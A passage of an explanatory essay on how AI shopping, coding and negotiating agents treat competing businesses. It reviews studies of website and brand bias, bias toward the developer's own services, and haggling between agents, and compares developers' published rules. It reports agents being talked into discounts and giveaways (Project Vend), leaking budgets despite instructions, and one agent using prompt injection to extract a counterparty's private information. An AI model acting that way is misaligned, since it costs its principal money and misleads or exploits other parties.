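The researchers then paired offers that differed by one requirement, and looked at cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse offer came from a preferred website and the better one from a dispreferred website, agents chose the worse offer at a median rate of 68%. The median was 2% when the websites were reversed and 19% when both were neutral, which is roughly how often an agent errs without a favourite.

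However, many of the websites the models avoided are not shops. Among the 20 most common sources in the product searches, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. An agent that picks a Walmart listing over a Facebook post may simply be choosing something the user can buy.

The comparisons with neutral websites suggest that avoidance of dispreferred websites explains much of the headline result. In the product searches, the median model chose the worse offer about 71% of the time when it came from a neutral website and the better one came from a dispreferred website. It did so about 35% of the time when the worse offer came from a preferred website and the better one came from a neutral website. That is still well above the roughly 20% between two neutral websites, so a preference for a website also makes the model more likely to choose a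 worse product from it.

### Hiding and swapping the names

A website's offers might also differ in ways that the list of requirements missed, such as how clearly they describe the product. To separate the effect of the name from these differences, the researchers showed eleven of the models the same results twice, first with all website names and addresses hidden and then with them restored. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of disfavoured ones by 5.9. Most of the change came from the web address alone.

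The researchers also ran a swap test, which exchanges one feature that should not matter and checks whether the decision changes. The agent chose between two products that met the same requirements, one with a preferred website's address and one with a dispreferred website's. The researchers then swapped the addresses without changing the descriptions. Llama 4 Maverick chose a product 82% of the time when it had the preferred address and 18% when it had the other. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were about 60% and 40%. The effect was smaller for hotels, where the gap ranged from 2.5 to 24.1 percentage points.

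### How a model comes to rely on a name

One possible cause of a preference for certain names is training that rewards good choices. In one experiment, researchers trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that met more requirements. They labelled the products with invented websites such as Kelto and Varnis. When one website had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose its product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When it had the better product in 20% of the training pairs, they chose its product about a quarter of the time.

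Real preferences may have begun in a similar way. Among the most common shopping websites, those with higher preference scores also tended to meet more of the users' requirements (correlation 0.78), so the models may have learned something true about each website's average offer. But they apply it even to individual offers whose details they could read, which is unfair to a good offer from a website with a mediocre average.

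Training can also undo this preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

The other proposed cause is missing information. One agent had to find a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. It chose Walmart's over eBay's because of "typical Walmart pricing". When the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings, all five models chose the preferred website less often, by between 3 and 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 96.4% to 93.6%, so the missing price was a small part of the reason for that model's preference.

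Telling the models that a web address has nothing to do with price barely changed their preference. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this is a poor remedy because it replaces one unsupported assumption with another and requires someone to decide which shop to help. Training on balanced examples, or getting the actual price, would be easier to defend to both shops.

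An earlier study, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), also found that telling models not to be biased did little when they chose between news articles. Telling them what the user wanted worked better. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, an instruction to focus on price raised the share of cases where it chose the cheapest from 48% to 70%. The ACES researchers found the same with position bias.

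### Choosing the developer's own services

Coding agents choose suppliers too, often without anyone noticing. If someone asks one to add translation to an app, it may write code that uses Google's or Amazon's translation service, and the app's owner then pays that company.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour services from their own developer or its close partner. The researchers used 20 kinds of task for which several providers offer comparable services, such as file storage and speech recognition. Some providers are more popular than others, so they compared each model with three whose developers had no known tie to the providers in the test: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google 47.0% of the time, compared with an average of 28.2% for these three, which gives it a bias towards Google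 of 18.8 percentage points.

The researchers measured this first with single prompts and then with agents that used tools to write a ten-file program. For the OpenAI models, they counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because of the companies' partnership.

| Model | Favoured provider tested | Single prompt (points) | Working as an agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
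| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI/Microsoft | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI/Microsoft | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

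All seven models that worked as agents favoured their own provider, and for six of them the bias was stronger than with single prompts. Listing the alternatives in the agent's instructions helped only sometimes. It reduced Nova Pro's bias from 51.0 points to 10.6 but left Gemini 2.5 Flash's at 39.

The negative figures make a deliberate policy of self-preferencing seem unlikely, at least at Google and Amazon. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite chose Amazon only 12% of the time and Google 45%. A company's models might favour its services because they were trained on more of its documentation. Catal and colleagues did not test the causes, which make no difference to what the app's owner pays, and they warn against inferring intent. They also point out that the services may differ in popularity and maturity.

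An agent's first choice also tended to carry over to later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for about 90% of its choices in later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. In comparable cases, the three independent models stayed with the same provider about 45% of the time. Using one provider can suit the owner, because it means one account and one bill. But it also makes the first choice much more important, and the owner may not know that the agent made that choice.

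Other tests of whether models favour their developers have had mixed results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. In *Value Leakage* (2026), newer models responded to a post that tagged an AI company by estimating the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic, GPT-5.5's did not change when it tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. Neither test involved buying anything, and Khan and colleagues found that the preferences models state can differ considerably from those their choices reveal, so anyone checking for self-preferencing should look at purchases.

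An agent that is loyal to its principal cannot favour its developer's products for the developer's sake, even where the EU's ban on self-preferencing does not apply. An app's owner may well prefer Google because the owner's other software runs there, and the agent should then choose Google regardless of who built the agent.

### Praise, polish and payment

Sellers can also influence the agent by how they describe themselves. *Advertising to Agents* tested this on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which had favoured the first of two identical software tools. Adding four kinds of praise, including phrases like "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. One superlative worked about as well as a checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution.

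Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with praise. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file and the praised tool could handle only 5 MB. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that did not cover the right region or language. A mismatch in region or language may be easier to notice than a numerical limit that is too small.

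Putting the limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. The model scored 84% with ordinary prose and no praise, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. The furniture maker could give its agent a table of prices, delivery times and carton strengths, and leave out the brochures.

AI-written descriptions may give sellers another advantage. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between product descriptions. The models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. No model showed a detectable extra preference for its own writing. The author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the figures come from the original researchers' public data. If the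 result holds for carton makers, Hale could gain orders from many buyers' agents by having a chatbot rewrite its brochure, without improving its cartons.

AI agents can be less likely to choose a product when the seller discloses that it paid for promotion. In exploratory tests in *Advertising to Agents*, a "Sponsored" label lowered the share choosing the tool with more sales language by 26 to 34 points in four of five models. The ACES shopping agents also penalised sponsored products. This protects buyers from some advertising. But payment is not evidence that a product is good or bad, and an honest seller that discloses it can lose to one that relies on unlabelled sales language.

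The penalty also depends on the agent's instructions. *Advertising to Agents* notes Wadi and Ma's finding that agents treat sponsored listings differently depending on whom they are told to serve. An agent that works for the advertiser can be very effective at promoting sponsored products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot persuaded many more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary placement in search results did. The researchers found no significant decline in the share of people who would keep the book rather than take a dollar among those the chatbot had persuaded. The readers may therefore have lost little, but the chatbot still drew them away from books without a sponsor.

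### One famous brand and nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 if they had treated the products equally.

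The advantage almost disappeared when an unknown product was clearly better. In these head-to-head comparisons, the models chose the real brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. Chu and Hou estimate that an unknown brand could win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. A smaller test with cables and batteries had similar results.

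The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When its rating advantage was the smallest tested, the unknown brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but 22% with Claude Sonnet. Even with larger advantages, its share with Claude levelled off at about 42%.

An unknown brand could also win by citing an invented clinical trial or a similar authority in its description. It then beat the real brand 73% of the time, although the products were otherwise identical. The false claim helped about as much as 0.17 extra stars. When all nine unknown brands made such claims, the real brand again won 94% of the time. But when only some did, the unknown brands that made no such claims were never recommended in 1,414 trials. An agent that accepts such claims without checking them therefore favours dishonest newcomers over honest ones.

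### Whether the experiments conflict

Chu and Hou found that agents usually chose a slightly better product over one with a famous name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, however, agents usually rejected an offer that met an extra requirement if it came from a website they disfavoured and its rival came from one they preferred. Much of the difference probably comes from what the agents could see. Chu and Hou gave every product a complete specification in the same format, so a higher rating was obvious. The agents in the other study saw extracts from web pages, which leave things out, and had to work out which requirements each offer met. They could miss an advantage, or suspect that an offer failed on something the extract did not mention.

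The experiments also used different kinds of names. An invented skincare brand has no reputation, while Facebook has one unrelated to selling shirts. Models' active avoidance of some brands explains much of the 68% figure, and Chu and Hou's experiments included no such brands.

In both studies, the favoured name usually wins when offers are equal. It is less clear how much better the other firm must be to win, which seems to depend on the model as well as the information. Claude was the hardest model to sway with a better rating in Chu and Hou's tests, but *Source Preference in the Wild* included no Claude model among its twelve. Testing the same models with both designs would help separate the effect of the model from that of the information.

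Each study fits a different stage of the furniture maker's purchase. The agent first has to find carton makers, and that search resembles the one in *Source Preference in the Wild*. A firm it passes over at this stage never gets to bid. Once the agent has a price, a delivery time and a quality grade from every carton maker it found, its task resembles the one in Chu and Hou's study, and a better bid should usually win.

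### When a name is a good reason

A firm's name can be good evidence of what its offer cannot show. Any carton maker can promise delivery in seven days, but a record of keeping such promises is a strong reason to believe it. Public buyers count past performance for the same reason, as the State Department did when it turned down Koniag. Models' choices can also reflect that a firm's reputation may cover only some of what it sells. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, models chose a seller labelled Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics but only 51% for groceries.

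The agent should therefore know what the reputation is for. If Dunmore delivered 58 of its last 60 orders on time, that may justify paying it an extra cent per carton. "Dunmore is a trusted name" is a much weaker reason, because nobody can check it and Hale cannot answer it. Models may also misjudge the evidence behind a name. Khan and colleagues found that some models preferred news sources with fewer followers, and that models often judged a source differently when its age was given in years rather than as a founding date.

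A name is a poor reason to favour a business when it only stands in for a fact the agent could find out. The agent that assumed Walmart's shirt was cheaper had no way to open the page, but a buying agent can usually ask Hale for its price in seconds. After that, the name should no longer affect the agent's view of the price. If Hale quotes 92 cents and Dunmore 93, it doesn't matter that Dunmore is usually cheaper.

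Hale will say that it is reliable whether or not it is, so the agent can ask for references or delivery records rather than take Hale's word for it. The agent should accept different kinds of proof from firms of different ages, as the UK government advises for financial checks. If Hale has no such proof, preferring Dunmore is a reasonable precaution, especially if a late delivery would stop the furniture maker's packing line.

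This precaution is hardest on new firms, which cannot build a record until someone buys from them. If a new carton maker's bid is otherwise as good as Dunmore's, the furniture maker could give the new firm a trial order of 500 cartons. The furniture maker bears the risk, so it should make that decision. It can do so only if its agent reports that Dunmore won on reputation.

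## Uneven bargains: Project Deal, Project Vend and price negotiation between agents

An agent that has compared the bids fairly may still have to haggle over the price. Suppose the furniture maker splits its order between Dunmore and Hale, and its agent bargains with each separately. For identical cartons, the agent pays Dunmore 91 cents and Hale 84. A public buyer would have to justify that gap. In private negotiations people expect prices to differ, and the courts have largely accepted this: in Volvo, separately negotiated deals had nothing comparable to be judged against, and in Unwired Planet a promise not to discriminate did not entitle every licensee to the best terms. It is therefore unclear what impartiality would require of the agent.

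### Equal prices or equal shares

One measure of how even a bargain is is how the two sides split the gain. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calculates this from each side's reservation price, the most the buyer would pay (b) or the least the seller would accept (s). If they agree on a price p, the seller's share of the gain is (p − s)/(b − s), and the buyer gets the rest. If the furniture maker would pay up to 94 cents and both carton makers would accept as little as 82 cents, there are 12 cents to divide. Dunmore gets 75% of that by selling at 91 cents, while Hale gets 17% by selling at 84.

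Equal shares can require unequal prices, however. Suppose Hale has older machines and cannot go below 90 cents. To give each carton maker half the gain, the agent would have to pay Hale 92 cents and Dunmore 88, which rewards Hale for being less efficient. If it paid both 91, Dunmore would get 75% of the gain and Hale 25%. "Equal terms" could therefore mean equal prices or equal shares of the gain, and these conflict whenever costs differ. Reservation prices are also private, so if carton makers learned that the agent equalised shares, they would all claim higher costs.

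A more practical standard is that the agent should respond the same way to the same offers and reasons, whichever firm gives them. If Hale had bargained as Dunmore did, an impartial agent would have paid Hale 91 cents too. Prices can still differ under this standard, but it doesn't settle which offers and reasons should earn a better price.

### A broken bike for $38 or $65

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about which belongings they would sell, what they wanted to buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

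The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Nobody knew which model they had. Because models were assigned at random, the researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of having better things to sell.

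People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. In the two mixed markets, 44 items were sold by Opus in one and by Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid an estimated $2.45 less when buying it. Together, these estimates imply that an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate Opus's advantage, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

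People's instructions to their agents mattered much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for asking price. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Anthropic notes that this contrasts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

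### What the losing side noticed

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents might not realise that they are worse off.

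The rankings are weak evidence for this. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but a group this small would also usually fail to reveal a real preference of 60 to 40. The employees may also have cared more about getting rid of a bike than about a few dollars. But they saw the results of all four markets before they answered, which gave them an unusually good chance to spot a low price, whereas Hale would see only its own 84 cents.

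### Electronics, cars and homes

The gap can be larger when the models differ more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, cars and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong model and compared the deals it made with itself to those it made with three weaker models, using 39 cases in which every pairing reached agreement.

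| Weaker model | Change in price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 | Change in price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −7% | +1% |

The weak sellers received 9.5% less on average. This is a percentage of the sale price, although Zhu and colleagues discuss it as lost profit, and the percentage loss of profit is much greater. If Hale makes cartons for 80 cents and sells them for 92, a price 9.5% lower cuts its profit from 12 cents a carton to about 3. Expensive homes also dominate the averages, so the exact figures are a poor guide to carton sales.

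Some of the losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, as a seller, agreed to prices below cost about 8% of the time. Some buying agents revealed their budgets when asked, despite instructions not to, and then accepted prices above retail after the seller raised its offer to match. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. For the same goods, the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

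### Better bargainers in 2026

These are old models, and newer ones bargain better. *PieArena* (2026) found that the best agents negotiate about as well as MBA students, based on 167 negotiations between people at an elite business school and more than 25,000 transcripts from AI agents. A better agent on one side does not close the gap, and a carton maker whose owner still answers buyers in the evenings could now be the weaker party.

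In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents. The researchers re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. This time, though, tough instructions helped slightly, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books that the employees they represented liked less, so that every agent could get one. That suited an event meant to get everybody a summer read, but the furniture maker would not want its agent to accept worse cartons so that Ostrow could make a sale.

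*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a company will not necessarily pay less by having a more capable model do its buying. In the paper's supply-chain negotiations, GPT-5.2 reached more balanced deals that left more of the gain to the seller. Suppliers might welcome this, but an agent that splits the gain because its training made it agreeable is giving away its principal's money without asking, which is disloyal even if the result looks fair.

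### Discounts for those who asked

Agreeableness had already cost Anthropic money in *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude was told to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, which others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube.

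An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

The shop lost money for its owner and was also unfair to its customers. An employee who paid the marked price got worse terms than a colleague who pestered the shopkeeper, although both wanted the same crisps and cost the shop the same to serve. Project Deal put agents of unequal ability on opposite sides of a deal, whereas the shop had one agent that would give in to anyone, and only the customers who pushed it benefited.

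For a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company switched to newer Claude models, let the shopkeeper see what it had paid for each item, and put another AI agent in charge of it as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so customers still got money from the shop in other ways. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, so it is a poor example of an independent check.

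Procedures worked better. Anthropic made the shopkeeper check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and improved its instructions about discounts. The shop began to make money, though some of the improvement may have come from employees growing tired of pressing for deals. The shopkeeper still accepted unsupported claims, including one employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

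Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the agent. They talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The reporters were trying to break the agent, which most customers would not do, but a supplier with a large contract at stake has a stronger motive to manipulate it than they did.

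### Circumstances, skill and pressure

One firm may get a better price than another because its costs or needs differ, because it bargains better, or because it flatters, pressures or misleads the agent. A duty to treat firms even-handedly applies differently in each case.

Differences in cost are the easiest to handle. If Ostrow saves the furniture maker 3 cents a carton by delivering straight to the packing line, the agent can pay Ostrow 3 cents more, and it should offer Dunmore and Hale the same premium for the same service. Differences in need are harder to handle. Hale might accept 84 cents because it has wages to pay on Friday, even though its cartons are worth as much to the furniture maker as Dunmore's. Requiring the agent to ignore Hale's willingness to sell for less would practically abolish bargaining, but the agent could still refrain from searching Hale's messages for signs of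 distress and using them to lower its offer.

Bargaining skill is partly the ability to find good reasons. Suppose Dunmore shows that the price of cardboard has risen by 2 cents a carton. The agent can check this, and if Hale buys the same cardboard, it can take the rise into account for Hale too, even if Hale never mentions it. This costs the furniture maker money, so its owner should decide whether to allow it. The rest of the skill is mostly patience, timing and a better model, and an even-handed agent cannot correct for those unless someone limits the bargaining itself.

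The duty of impartiality applies most fully to flattery, pressure and false claims, because an agent that resists them is both fair to other customers and loyal to its principal. A discount that a customer gets by pleading costs the shop money and puts quieter customers at a disadvantage. The agent should therefore make a concession only for a reason it would accept from any firm in the same position, and it should record that reason. For example, it should give a discount to a customer who cites their loyalty only if the principal offers one for loyalty. Treating identical messages identically is too weak a rule, since an agent that gave free goods to anyone who begged would satisfy it.

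*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents instructed by participants. Warm agents tended to do better. Aggressive ones sometimes won strong terms but reached deadlock more often, as Walsh reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Some of the benefit of warmth may be legitimate, because a friendly negotiator may find a deal that suits both sides, such as a lower price in return for a longer contract. A buying agent should accept the same deal from a curt supplier, and it has no reason to pay more because a supplier compliments it.

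An agent also needs to know how far to trust the other side. In one of the competition's negotiations, an agent tried to extract private information through prompt injection, by hiding instructions to the other agent in an ordinary message. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiation between models and wants its agents to be sceptical without becoming paranoid. Anthropic has also asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the other party, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Too much suspicion would also be unfair if the agent demanded proof from unfamiliar firms but accepted everything Dunmore said without proof.

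### The case for leaving weak bargainers alone

Many people would say that the furniture maker did nothing wrong by paying Hale 84 cents a carton, because Hale agreed to the price and could have refused, found another customer or used a better agent. The furniture maker employs an agent to buy cheaply, and one that settled for 88 cents when Hale would have taken 84 would cost it an extra $800 a month on 20,000 cartons. A rule that protected weak bargainers would also encourage firms to act weak. Under the Robinson-Patman Act, a seller can't use bargaining skill to justify a price gap, but the Act protects competing buyers of goods, and Dunmore and Hale are sellers here.

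This is convincing for one purchase between two firms of similar size, but less so when a very large buyer uses one agent to bargain with thousands of small suppliers. A human purchasing department lacks the time to find the lowest price each supplier would accept, so it leaves many of them alone or offers standard terms, whereas an agent has the time. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) warns that suppliers with few resources could suffer as large companies automate their supply chains. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, suggests there that firms should be more open about their use of AI and that this may require government intervention.

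The ordinary defence also relies on Hale being able to respond to a bad deal, but Hale will not look for a better agent or another customer if it thinks 84 cents is the going rate. Knowing that it is dealing with an AI agent would help Hale a little, but Hale still would not know what Dunmore gets.

### A limit on the spread

A buyer could instead publish a price range, for example 88 to 93 cents per carton of this grade, and leave it only for listed reasons such as faster delivery. Its agent could still bargain, but the prices paid to two suppliers in the same position would differ by at most 5 cents, however good their agents were.

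One objection is that every supplier would then ask for 93 cents. A published minimum also makes no sense when suppliers compete for a single contract. If Hale bids 84 cents to beat Dunmore, refusing the bid would take away Hale's best means of winning. The range suits a buyer that deals with many suppliers of a standard product and expects to buy from most of them. Even then, the buyer would need to set the range carefully, because one based on last year's bargains would preserve any advantage the better bargainers already had.

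*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern that markets of AI agents could increase inequality, and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. A sealed-bid auction would leave less room for charm or persistence because each firm only names a price, but it would not help a firm whose agent is bad at choosing that price.

A private limit avoids some of these problems. The furniture maker could let its agent bargain freely, then compare each month what it paid different suppliers for the same grade of carton. If two suppliers' prices differed by more than 3 cents and no listed reason explained the gap, the agent would raise the lower price at the next renewal. This resembles the Southern Glazer's settlement, which also compares pairs of sales and tolerates small gaps. Suppliers could not aim for the top of the range, because they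 would not know it. But Hale could not check whether the furniture maker kept to its limit, so a very large buyer might need an outside auditor.

Any such limit costs the principal money, so unless the law requires one, the principal should decide whether to have it and how wide to make it. The agent doesn't need the principal's permission to query an obvious mistake. If Hale's agent offers cartons at 9.2 cents instead of 92, the furniture maker's agent should ask whether the decimal point is in the wrong place. Accepting at once would exploit a fault in Hale's software, and the furniture maker might never receive the cartons, even with a signed contract.

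## A draft specification, set against the published rules for AI models

The furniture maker can instruct its agent, but the model inside the agent already has rules from its developer. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Models do not follow these texts perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on an earlier version of its constitution. The texts are still the natural starting point for a specification, because a rule about bidders has to fit with everything else the developer trains the model to do.

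### People the model does not work for

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It organised the new text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms. Following those norms could lead an agent to treat businesses impartially in some respects, because professional buyers often give every bidder the same deadline. But the agent would have to work out for itself which norms apply to a private purchase of cartons.

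The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more specific about outsiders. When the model interprets an instruction, it should consider the likely goals of third parties as well as those of users, developers and OpenAI. It should also prefer actions that cause little disruption to "non-users". OpenAI mentions a "counterparty" when advising the model to check whether that party can be trusted.

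The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revised Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. However, one change that matters for bidders is that the rule on side effects, which contained the protection for non-users and which nobody could override, is now a default that a user can set aside with an explicit instruction. OpenAI also added that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that must keep Dunmore's price secret could not have a second agent leak it.

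The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, the subject of *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", under which the model should apply the same standards in similar situations, including when it ranks or judges. This comes close to a duty towards Dunmore, Hale and Ostrow. But it is also the old formula that like cases should be treated alike, and Westen's objection applies to it, because an agent that reads only the first three bids on any list would comply.

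Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post about the text, includes a related rule that Claude should be courteous to AI agents that are not its principals. The chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others".

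Anthropic is right that the agent should act for the furniture maker and still give some weight to Hale's interests. But these rules concern one outsider at a time. An agent could be honest and courteous to all three carton makers and still ask only Dunmore and Ostrow about pallets. Its treatment of Hale would look wrong only when compared with its treatment of the other two. Anthropic names fairness among the values Claude should weigh, but doesn't specify which firms to compare, which reasons justify different treatment or how large a difference matters.

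In *Avoiding harm*, Anthropic makes one helpful distinction, holding Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what someone has told it to do. By that standard, an agent needs a better justification for favouring the first name on a list than for following the furniture maker's stated preference for Hale.

### Honesty with the other side

Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and it should not deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. If Dunmore has bid 93 cents, Claude should not tell Ostrow that a rival has bid 91, even if the furniture maker asks it to. It can still keep quiet about how much the furniture maker is willing to pay.

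OpenAI leaves more to the principal. The October 2025 Model Spec lists deception, along with hacking, among the high-risk activities that the model must avoid "unless explicitly authorized by applicable instructions". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes truthfulness as a default that an explicit instruction can override. So the furniture maker could apparently authorise a bluff about a rival's bid. OpenAI's ban on unlawful conduct might still prevent it, because a lie of this kind made the Kroger grocery chain liable under the Robinson-Patman Act. But Ostrow cannot see the agent's instructions, so it could not tell a real rival bid from an authorised bluff.

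Letting buyers tell their agents to invent offers also hurts honest buyers, because a seller then has less reason to believe a true quote, and so less reason to match it.

### Favouring the developer, or whoever pays

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec bars the model from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In its example, the model should tell someone who is short of money and asks about upgrading from the free plan that the free plan may be enough. Anthropic lets Claude consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's conduct could do to the company. Otherwise, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people.

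OpenAI's rule covers the model's goals, but a model can be biased without aiming to be. For example, Catal and colleagues found a bias towards OpenAI and Microsoft in GPT-5.4, which may come only from its training data. To exclude such a bias, a specification has to cover the model's choices as well as its goals.

There is also a gap concerning firms that build applications on a model. OpenAI lets these firms give instructions that take priority over the user's. In one of its examples, a shop's agent steers customers away from competitors' products and towards the shop's own, which is fine if customers know whose agent it is. But suppose a software vendor sells the furniture maker a buying agent and tells it to prefer carton makers that pay the vendor a commission. The vendor is not a language model provider, so the ban on upselling does not clearly apply to it.

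OpenAI has also partly explained how it ranks merchants. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance. When several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered factors such as availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. Counting Instant Checkout may have helped shoppers by saving them a visit to another website, but it also favoured merchants that paid OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the weights, so merchants could not tell how much this factor mattered.

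### Ten draft clauses

Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to rules. It accepts that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but warns that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle the messy cases. Much of that case law already exists for the treatment of businesses, and the draft below adapts it.

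| | Clause | Borrowed from | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
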